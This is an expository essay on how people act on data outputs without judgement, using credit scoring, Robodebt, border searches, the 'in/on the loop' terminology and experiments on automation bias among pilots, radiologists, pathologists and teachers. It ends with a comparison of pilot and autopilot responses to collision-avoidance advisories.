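# People acting automatically on data outputs, and how this differs from action by an automated system

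## Three ways a data output can lead to an action

A data output is anything that a data system produces as a basis for action, such as a credit score, a fraud flag, an alert on a hospital monitor, a ranking of job applicants, a recommended treatment or a proposed payment. It affects people only through a decision pipeline, the chain of steps from the data through the output to an action that affects someone. Banks, hospitals, police forces, benefit offices and social media companies all run such pipelines, and many of them put a person between the output and the action.

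A person who receives a data output may exercise judgement, which means weighing the output against other reasons or evidence in a way that could have led to a different action. Or the person may perform an automatic human act, which means acting on the output without any judgement in that case. In an automated system action, a machine acts on the output without a person intervening. The automatic human act is the hardest of the three to recognise, because it looks like a considered decision from the outside and its effects can be identical to those of a machine's action.

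A person who follows an output has still exercised judgement in this sense if they read the evidence, found that it supported the output and would have acted differently had the evidence been different. They need not treat every case as unique, although many arguments for human involvement rely on that idea. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, finds that these arguments implicitly appeal to the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from previous cases, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. A statistical score cannot assess a case this way, because it is built by generalising from previous cases. But a loan officer who relies on twenty years of similar borrowers is generalising too, and she still exercises judgement if the file in front of her could change what she does.

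### One refused loan, three routes

Credit scoring is a simple example. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007, describes a score as a snapshot of a consumer's estimated risk. Classic FICO scores, the best-known kind in the United States, run from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk. They rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. Each bank sets its own cut-off according to how much risk it wants to take. It also chooses where in its process to use the score, and whether to use it alone or with other information about the applicant.

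According to the chapter, scores only approximate risk, and missing data can make them wrong. A model may look at how much of the available credit a person is using. If a card issuer never reported the card's limit to the credit bureau, the model might use the person's highest past balance instead. Suppose an applicant owes $1,900 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and her highest balance has been $2,000. She is using 19 per cent of her credit, but the model computes 95 per cent, and her score drops.

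Suppose further that she scores 612, that the bank's cut-off is 640, and that her file contains a card statement showing the true limit. The bank refuses the loan. It could get there in three ways:

(a) An officer weighs the score alongside the applicant's file. She notices the limit on the card statement and concludes that the score of 612 should be higher. She also sees that the repayments would take half of the applicant's monthly income, and she refuses the loan for that reason. She would have approved it if the file had shown a higher income.

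(b) An officer sees a score of 612 and clicks "refuse", as he does for every score under 640. He could open the file and has the power to approve, but he does neither.

(c) Software compares 612 with 640 and sends the refusal.

The applicant gets the same letter in all three cases. All three also involve human judgement, since managers had to choose 640 rather than 620 or 660. But the managers were judging a class of applicants, and under (b) and (c) nobody weighed the card statement.

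Suppose a thousand people apply and two hundred score below the cut-off. The officer who always clicks and the software both refuse those two hundred, so their tables of applicants, scores and outcomes would be identical. A log of button presses would distinguish the two, but only by showing that someone pressed a button. The officer who reads files will probably produce a different table, because she will find that some of the two hundred deserve a loan. The FDIC chapter calls such departures from the score overrides and says banks should track them.

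An organisation chart shows a credit officer with the power to approve or refuse, whether that officer reads the files or clicks through them. Both kinds of officer can have the same job title, job description and screen. Someone looking at the chart will therefore class the officer who clicks through with the colleague who reads, although someone comparing outcomes will class him with the software.

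| | Officer weighs score and file | Officer always clicks "refuse" under 640 | Software sends the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person present at this step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person has authority to approve | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person judges this case | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome for the 200 below the cut-off | Some may get the loan | All refused | All refused |
| Organisation chart | Credit officer decides | Credit officer decides | No officer at this step |

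Credit card refusals show the software route in practice. Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, reported in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined a financial company €492,000 after automated decisions rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good creditworthiness. Its Berlin counterpart, BlnBDI, had earlier fined a bank €300,000 over one automated credit card refusal, as reported in *Computer sagt Nein* ("Computer says no", 2023). The Berlin fine was for the bank's lack of transparency about the decision, and the Hamburg fine concerned customers' rights when a decision is automated; neither was simply for automating the decision. Those rights are a large part of why it matters whether an officer's click makes a refusal any less automated.

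### Presence, authority and judgement

People who say that "a human makes the final decision" tend to conflate three things: that a person is present, that the person has authority to decide, and that the person judges the case at hand. A person can be present without having that authority, or have it without judging the case.

Partially self-driving cars are the clearest example of a person being present without any real chance to decide. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) considers the cars of the time, in which the law typically still required a human driver. According to the studies he cites, a driver needs around 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. The driver can't do anything useful in an emergency that leaves less time than that. Wagner concludes that the driver is there largely to reassure the public and to be liable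 after an accident.

People may also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Client advisers could formally override the category. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser in such an office might have studied a case closely and concluded that the algorithm was wrong, but her view could not change the outcome. It therefore does not count as judgement in the sense defined above, which requires the authority to act otherwise.

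Giving a person the authority to override a system does not guarantee that they will exercise judgement. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS report, they had the theoretical power, and the understanding, to override the system, but investigations found that many employees processed notices without proper review.

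One of the flawed assumptions listed in the EDPS report is that no automated decision-making takes place when a human supervises the system. The report argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process becomes in effect equivalent to an automated one. The two processes are equivalent in what happens to the person affected by the decision, but the law and the staff may well treat them differently.

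### Quasi-automation

Wagner calls this arrangement quasi-automation, which he defines as a way of reaching decisions that would be fully automated except that it includes people only as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism". The officer who always clicks "refuse" under 640 is a pure example.

Wagner coined the term "quasi-automation" because special rules for purely automated decisions cease to apply once a person rubber-stamps the result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) attaches safeguards to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, those words cover a refusal sent by software but not one that an officer approves with a click, even though the click does nothing for the applicant. An organisation could then escape the rules by hiring someone to press a button. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect the vast majority of AI deployments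 to fall outside the "solely automated" category, though they offer no count. How literally regulators and courts read the word "solely" has changed over time. Wagner wanted the rules for full automation to extend to quasi-automation. He proposed seven criteria for recognising it, and he criticised the habit in liability law of blaming either the human or the machine.

Wagner's fullest example is the border search. Police systems combine airline passenger records with other data, such as social media data bought from private companies, to estimate the probability that a traveller belongs to a group of criminals. Officers set a probability threshold and search the people the system flags as above it. They are free in theory to ignore a hit, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow it. They have little time to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, 12 seconds on average according to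 the EU border agency Frontex. Each search also tests the system, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to the police force.

Some of these officers do exercise judgement when they adjust the algorithm. They can add a variable, such as whether the traveller paid for the ticket in cash, and see whether the system then catches more smugglers. This affects future searches but doesn't help the traveller at the desk now, much as the bank's choice of 640 doesn't help the applicant whose card limit was misreported.

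The evidence for the border case is thin. Wagner bases his claim that officers rarely disregard a hit partly on conversations with people who know the system, and he reports no figures on how often they do so. The concept doesn't depend on this example, but the example doesn't provide a measured rate of rubber-stamping.

The term has also come to be used much more broadly. The EDPS report applies "quasi-automation" to configurations in which system recommendations influence human decisions. This includes the officer who weighs the score with the file, and who is right to be influenced by it because it carries information. If influence were enough, almost every decision that used data would be quasi-automated and the word would stop being useful. Wagner's narrower sense, in which the person adds nothing but formal approval, distinguishes the two loan officers.

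### In, on and out of the loop

The human role in an automated process is usually described in relation to a loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, gives the common meanings. A human in the loop has some direct involvement in the process, a human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a human out of the loop (or off it) is absent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The managers who chose the cut-off of 640 are over the loop.

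These phrases come from more than one field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how "human in the loop" now combines the aviation idea of a user who must prevent unintended harm, the weapons idea of a person who must authorise consequential actions, and the machine-learning idea of a person whose input helps to train the system. Somebody could do any one of these jobs well while neglecting the other two.

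In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to make the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" usable by defining them through cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation levels. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto before going ahead. On the scale this is one small step towards automation, but by their definitions the person moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

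Under these definitions, both loan officers are in the loop, because no refusal goes out until one of them acts. The software runs with nobody in the loop, and a supervisor who can stop its letters before they leave the building is on the loop. The definitions are clear and usable, but they don't separate the officer who reads the file from the officer who doesn't. Baum and Laux explicitly say that a person who must click "approve" every time and does so without genuine judgement is still in the loop, but does not thereby become an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their scheme and says more bluntly that a gate passed routinely supplies no oversight at all.

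The term "on the loop" is no more informative, because it covers both a supervisor who reads every refusal and lets it go because it is sound, and one who never looks at the screen. The same letters may go out under both. Baum and Laux note that watching without intervening still matters, since the supervisor would have stopped a defective letter. The first supervisor, though outside the process, may be exercising more judgement than the clicking officer inside it.

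Writers disagree on whether a person who can only accept or reject what the machine proposes is "in the loop" or "on the loop". Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, treat such a person as trivially monitoring the machine, which they class as "on the loop". They would therefore place a clerk who can release a refusal letter or hold it back, but cannot grant the loan, on the loop. Baum and Laux would place her in the loop, because the letter cannot go out without her.

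Wilson and colleagues would drop the "in the loop" metaphor in most settings. They argue that it made sense in control engineering, where information runs from a robot's sensors to a controller and instructions run back to its motors, so an engineer could extend a real circuit to pass through a person. A decision system has no such circuit, because a refused loan, for example, does not routinely feed back to the sources of the data behind it. They also note that in everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping her informed without normally expecting her to act. Because the phrase can mean either controlling a process or being told about it, it can easily make a weak safeguard sound strong, which is the practice their title names. Baum and Laux show that careful definitions can remove much of the vagueness, but the definitions leave out judgement because they specify only where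 a person stands in the chain of causes.

A pipeline can therefore start to work differently while its label stays the same. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, in-the-loop control is the strongest and slowest form of control, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when cases come too fast. A loan officer who starts out reading every file may end up clicking "refuse" on every application that scores under 640, even though the bank hasn't changed its software, its staffing or its description of the process.

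## How people come to act on an output without judging it

A bank officer may click "refuse" on every score under 640 for any of four reasons. Repetition may have made the click a habit. He may have decided months ago to follow the score because he thinks it predicts better than he does. His manager may penalise anyone who approves a low score. Or he may have two hundred applications to clear by five o'clock. The bank's records look the same in every case, but the point at which he stops using his own judgement differs. Researchers have studied some of these causes much more than others.

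### Habit

Much of what psychologists know about automatic responses goes back to experiments with letters on a screen. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) had people search for target letters among distractors. In consistent mapping, targets were never used as distractors, while in varied mapping a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. With varied mapping, each extra letter made the search take longer, however much people practised. After enough practice with consistent mapping, the number of letters made almost no difference to search time.

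After 2,100 trials of consistent practice, the experimenters swapped the two sets of letters, so that the old distractors became the targets. Performance fell below its starting level, and people needed nearly 1,000 more trials to return to it. They knew the new instructions, but the old response kept interfering.

A score with a fixed cut-off comes close to a consistent mapping, because the officer makes the same click for any number under 640. The applicant's file is closer to a varied mapping. An income of $3,000 a month may support one loan and rule out another, so reading a file takes effort even for someone who has read thousands. With practice, the click takes almost no effort while reading stays slow, so the officer saves more and more time and effort by skipping the file.

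In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) proposed that each time a person deals with something, memory stores a separate trace of it, an "instance", together with the response. In this account, the next encounter starts the person both working out the answer and retrieving a past one from memory, and whichever finishes first produces the response. Working it out takes about as long as before, but the more instances memory holds, the sooner one of them is likely to be retrieved. Logan had people check sums such as "A + 2 = C". At first they counted through the alphabet, but after enough practice they remembered the answers.

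If the theory carries over to the bank, the officer never decides to stop reading files. In his first week he works out what to do with a score of 612, and by his sixth month he remembers what he does with that score. An unfamiliar case should make him work out an answer again, because he has none to remember. But the applicant whose card issuer never reported her limit has an ordinary-looking score, and the missing limit shows only in the file, which he no longer opens.

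In *The Four Horsemen of Automaticity*, Bargh (1994) separates four features of an automatic process: the person is unaware of it, doesn't intend it, spends little attention on it and can't control it. Few processes have all four. The officer's click is automatic mainly because it takes so little attention that he can do it while talking on the phone. It isn't a reflex, because he knows that he is clicking and could stop if someone asked him to, though he may not have noticed that he stopped reading.

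Rasmussen (1983), an engineer who studied the operators of industrial plants, divided behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour, such as steering a car, runs smoothly without conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule to a familiar cue, as when a loan officer refuses every application with a score under 640. When people have no rule, they turn to knowledge-based behaviour, which means reasoning from goals and from an understanding of how the system works. An officer does this when she asks whether a missing card limit has lowered the score. Rasmussen also distinguished a sign, which triggers a rule, from a symbol, which a person reasons about, and the same score of 612 can be either, depending on the officer.

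These theories come from studies of letter tasks, arithmetic and control-room work. Applying them to credit officers or benefit clerks is an extrapolation, but a plausible one where the cue is consistent and there are thousands of cases.

### A standing policy of deference

An officer may also have exercised judgement earlier, about the score in general. Suppose he spends his first three months reading every file and comparing his own view with the score. He finds that the score is usually right where they differ, and decides to follow it from then on. This is a standing policy of deference, a decision made in advance to follow a certain kind of output without assessing each case. Most people have a few such policies. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority CNIL, gives the example of letting an algorithm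 choose the quickest route to work, which does little harm.

Whether the policy is sensible depends on a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *q* the chance that reading the file would reveal the mistake, *L* the loss from a wrong refusal and *c* the cost of reading a file. Reading is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 5 of every 100 refusals are wrong, and reading the files would catch 3 of them. Each wrong refusal costs the bank and the applicant a combined $400, and reading a file costs $15. Reading all 100 files would cost $1,500 and save $1,200, so the officer is right not to read them. If a large card issuer then stops reporting credit limits and the number of wrong refusals doubles to 10, reading would catch 6 and save $2,400. Skipping the files is now a mistake, but the officer can't easily discover this without reading them.

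The averages can also mislead him from the start. Wrong refusals may always have been common among customers of that one card issuer. If so, he would do better to follow the score except for those customers, but to do that he has to look at something other than the score.

An officer who follows the score as a matter of policy, rather than out of habit, can give his reasons and say what would change his mind. But a year of repeating the same click may turn the policy into a habit, and he may then keep following the score after his reasons no longer hold.

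### Compulsion

Some people act on an output because they are not allowed to do otherwise, like the Polish job advisers whose managers prohibited overrides. Pressure can have the same effect. Suppose the officer may approve a score of 612 but has to write a justification, and a default on such a loan counts against him in his annual review. A refusal needs no justification, and nobody will find out if it was wrong, because the applicant never had the chance to repay. He can therefore expect blame only for mistaken approvals. Barot describes a general pattern in which an organisation attributes responsibility for a decision to the algorithm, so people see departing from it as risky for themselves and are more inclined to accept it.

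Compulsion removes judgement in two stages. At first the officer may still read the file and form a view but, like the Polish advisers, he can't act on it. Later he stops forming a view, because reading the file takes time and doesn't change the decision. If the bank then lifts the penalty, he may still not read the file.

Accountability can also lead people to check an output. In a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may just be more likely to report feeling accountable. Still, officers have a reason to read the file if they must answer for getting the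 decision right, but a reason not to if they must answer only for departing from the score.

### Overload

An officer with 200 refusals to review in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, he can read 48 and must click through the other 152 without a proper reading, even if he is conscientious and thinks poorly of the score. The border guards, with 12 seconds per traveller, have even less time. The officer may also lack information. If his screen shows a score and two buttons, and the card statement is in another department's system, he has nothing to weigh the score against even on a quiet day.

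In their review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent about monitoring a machine when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

Commentators disagree about how much of this counts as bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, because bias implies that the person could have checked. They apply this to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. They cite evidence that analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after only a few seconds. Others have called this automation bias, but Jovchevski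 and colleagues argue that, to the extent that analysts had no time to verify anything, the killings that resulted from errors were a wrongful or malicious use of the system. Their distinction is useful in other cases too, because calling an error bias draws attention to a person's psychology when the fault may lie in the number of cases someone assigned to that person.

### The same click

Suppose the woman with the misreported card limit applies to four branches of the same bank, and at each one an officer clicks "refuse" three seconds after her file arrives. One officer refuses out of habit, one because of a policy he adopted last spring, one because he fears his manager, and one because 60 people are waiting. The log shows four refusals, each made after three seconds by an officer with the same powers.

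Asking officers whether they judged an output might help, but their answers would need checking. Airline pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. An officer who acts from habit could likewise sincerely recall looking at the file even if they had not.

One route can also lead to another. During the December rush, an officer may start accepting outputs without reading the files because he has no time, and then keep doing so in January when he has time. He may later defend this as a policy because he has noticed that nobody ever complains. An observer could tell the routes apart only by how each officer reacts to a change. Shorter queues, for example, would probably get an overloaded officer to read the files again, but would not change what a frightened officer does.

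### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking other available information. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong output. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of it but follows the system anyway. The officer who leaves the file closed shows the weak kind. He would show the strong kind if he noticed the card limit and still refused because he assumed the computer must be right.

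The research began in aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist gave pilots the wrong engine to shut down during a simulated engine fire. Three quarters of the pilots shut it down, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake.

The best-known early experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, used 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Students flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events over the eight trials. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them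 what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the performance gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

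But the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Always following the aid would have given a similar score, 88, but the averages for each type of event suggest that the students neither simply copied it nor checked it reliably. They responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, and wrongly to about five of the 88 on which it was correct.

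Skitka concludes that the missed events are unique to automated settings. But the experiment compared an automated aid only with no aid. It had no group with a human assistant who made the same mistakes, so it does not show whether the students were deferring to a machine or just to whoever was helping them.

In a follow-up with 144 students, neither telling them that they must verify every instruction nor adding a second crew member significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Not knowing that they should check apparently wasn't the reason for their errors.

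Clinicians make the same errors. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, singles out a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. Right suggestions presumably helped the readers too, so the drop is probably larger than the harm the wrong ones did compared with reading unaided. Readers who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row also had some reason to keep following them, though this became a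 bad policy once the experimenters introduced wrong ones.

Studies differ on whether experience helps people avoid errors when they use automated systems. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 per cent. Each of these figures is based on only 30 readings. Jovchevski and colleagues report that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. One possible explanation is that people who spend years in a job learn how to check a system, but also learn that they seldom need to.

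People who change their minds after seeing an AI's output may still have judged the case afresh. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram. Some said the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked. Others said they trusted the AI more than their own first view. The first group had looked at the image again and the second perhaps had not, but a table of readings before and after the AI's output would show the same revision for both.

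### Twenty-eight pathologists

In the most detailed recent experiment, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years in the field, to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images unaided and then, two weeks later, assessed the same images with a working AI model's prediction on screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. One common genetic test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent.

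In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of the threshold along with the AI. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right answer with the AI's help. Experts followed wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in each condition. Their errors in those cases did seem larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. These figures come from very few cases, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test them for significance. They also point out that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown.

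The 7 per cent is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among assessments where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and experts' estimates vary from day to day, so some of the 38 might have changed sides without it.

Mostly the experts did not adopt the AI's answer at all. They moved towards it. Researchers measure such movement with the weight of advice, *w*, in the equation

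final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × advice.

The weight a person gives to advice runs from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. With a closely related measure, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 20 per cent and the AI's is 40. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5, her final estimate is 30, on the other side of the threshold. If the correct figure were 20, this would count as automation bias, even though she gave her own estimate as much weight as the AI's. Averaging one's estimate with a competent adviser's is usually sensible, and the AI did reduce the experts' average error.

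Experiments on automation bias count how often people follow wrong outputs. People may do so after weighing an output badly, or after weighing it well and being unlucky, and both cases are very different from an officer clicking without looking. The experiments therefore show that wrong outputs influence what people do, but give only indirect evidence of how often people fail to judge at all.

### Dismissal, distrust and selective following

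People can also reject outputs without judging them. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed existing studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts. Many of these overrides were right, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But when nearly every alert is irrelevant, "close" becomes the consistent response to a pop-up, just as "refuse" is to a score under 640. A doctor who closes an alert without reading it is acting automatically, even though the record shows that the doctor overrode the software.

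Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even where it outperforms people. Barot describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts instead, although those could contain up to twice as much error. This resembles a standing policy of distrust, and like a policy of trust, it can be applied without judging the case at hand. In a psychiatric study that Barot also reviews, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning followed its treatment recommendations less often, whether or not the recommendations were correct, so their familiarity apparently did not help them tell good advice from bad.

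People may also follow an output when it suits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this selective adherence and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and did not follow the algorithm more. The second, with 904 people, also found no automation bias, but participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, and this may have made the civil servants more careful.

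Together, these experiments cast doubt on the idea that people defer to machines in particular. Barot reports a similar finding from Gaube and colleagues (2021), who showed doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not change how much good or bad advice affected their diagnoses.

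Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that labelling a mark as an AI's or a colleague's does matter under some conditions. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, and attributed the mark at random to a colleague or an AI. They also gave the teachers a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so a fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh, while the others saw only one, so a fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

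Teachers deferred more to the harsh mark when they believed an AI had given it. The marks they gave differed from the fair one by 1.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points when they believed a colleague had given the harsh mark. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. The label made no significant difference when the mark was lenient.

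The reason for the effect is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers' belief in the harsh AI's ability. But they report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both situations, and they asked for these ratings only after the teachers had given their marks. The mark of 5 was three points off. When it was presented as a colleague's, it still left teachers' marks 1.4 points from the fair mark, although they had the correct answers in front of them. The AI label added a few tenths of a point to that gap.

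## How an automatic human act differs from an automated system's act

A loan officer who clicks "refuse" on every credit score under 640 does what software would do, as long as everything works as the bank expects. The two differ when the data are wrong, when conditions change, or when somebody asks why the bank refused a particular loan.

### What a person can notice

The software compares two numbers. The officer sees the same numbers, along with the rest of the screen, the queue and his colleagues. If a data feed breaks and every applicant suddenly scores zero, he will probably stop after a handful of cases and ring the IT department, even if nobody has told him that a run of zeros is suspicious. The software will stop only if a programmer thought of this problem and wrote a check for it.

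He is much less likely to catch the misreported card limit, because it is in the file he doesn't open. A person acting automatically can therefore catch errors that are visible on the screen and strange enough to interrupt a routine. A programmed check can catch many of the same errors, and does so every time, so the person's advantage is in catching errors that nobody foresaw.

Wagner points out that automated cars typically fail by misidentifying an object, while human drivers typically fail because their attention lapses. A driver may therefore recognise an obstacle that the car has mistaken for something harmless. But drivers find the car's errors very hard to predict, so they don't know when to look, and their attention is likely to lapse after hours of watching a car that needs no help.

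### Variation, speed and scale

Simple software gives the same answer to the same score every time. The officer may misclick when he is tired, approve a 638 because he is in a good mood, or refuse a 641 because a colleague has just got into trouble over a default. Habit makes his responses more consistent, but they are never perfectly consistent.

This variation is unfair to applicants, since two people with the same score can get different answers for no good reason. But if the score is wrong for customers of one card issuer, perfectly consistent software refuses every one of them who falls below 640, while the officer's lapses let a few through. Consistency also makes the software easier to test. A bank that tests it on a score of 612 knows how it will treat the next 612, as long as nobody changes the code. After a day of watching the officer, the bank can only estimate how likely the officer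 is to refuse the next 612. Some AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so testing them is more like watching the officer.

The faster a person or system acts, the further an error can spread before somebody stops it. At three seconds a click, the officer handles 20 cases a minute. If the data feed breaks and nobody notices for half an hour, he will have refused at most 600 people. The software may have refused everyone in the queue at every branch within the first minute. The officer's slowness limits the damage, but in other settings, such as a cockpit, acting slowly is dangerous.

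### Records and change over time

Well-designed software can record the score, the cut-off, the version of the code and the time. If the bank keeps that version, it can run the case again a year later and get the same refusal. The bank can't reproduce an officer's decision this way, and he may misremember the case. But software records only what its designers chose to record, and the applicant may not be able to learn why she scored 612 even from a full record of a complicated model's calculations.

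A bank officer can stop reading files without any record of the change, whereas software works the same way until someone changes it. The software's results can still get worse if its data changes, for example if a card issuer stops reporting credit limits. A bank therefore has to keep checking the data in either case, but if it relies on an officer, it also has to check that the officer is still reading the files.

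### Reasons and refusal

If the applicant asks the officer why he refused her, he can say that she scored 612. Software can print the same sentence in a letter. But the officer may realise how weak his answer sounds, open the file and change his mind, and he may treat the next applicant differently. He can also tell his manager that the scores look wrong, refuse to continue, or resign and talk to a newspaper. A bank that wants to do something indefensible to its customers can use software to do it without needing his cooperation. On the other hand, the officer can be bullied or exhausted, unlike software. People can also blame him, whether or not he deserves it.

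### A pilot and an autopilot with the same instruction

Aviation offers a close comparison because a pilot and an autopilot can carry out the same instruction. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard device that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic". If a collision looks possible, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the devices coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

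Airlines train pilots to obey these advisories without debate. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes an immediate and correct response as essential. The international standard assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds, then accelerates the aircraft up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, so the whole response takes up to about eight seconds.

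Airbus has built a function that lets the autopilot respond instead. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an aircraft with this function flies the advisory by itself if the autopilot is on. Otherwise, the pilot flies it by following cues on a display. About a third of Airbus A330s and A320-family aircraft had the function in September 2021. In trials in Toulouse, described in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011), automation cut the delay to no more than four seconds.

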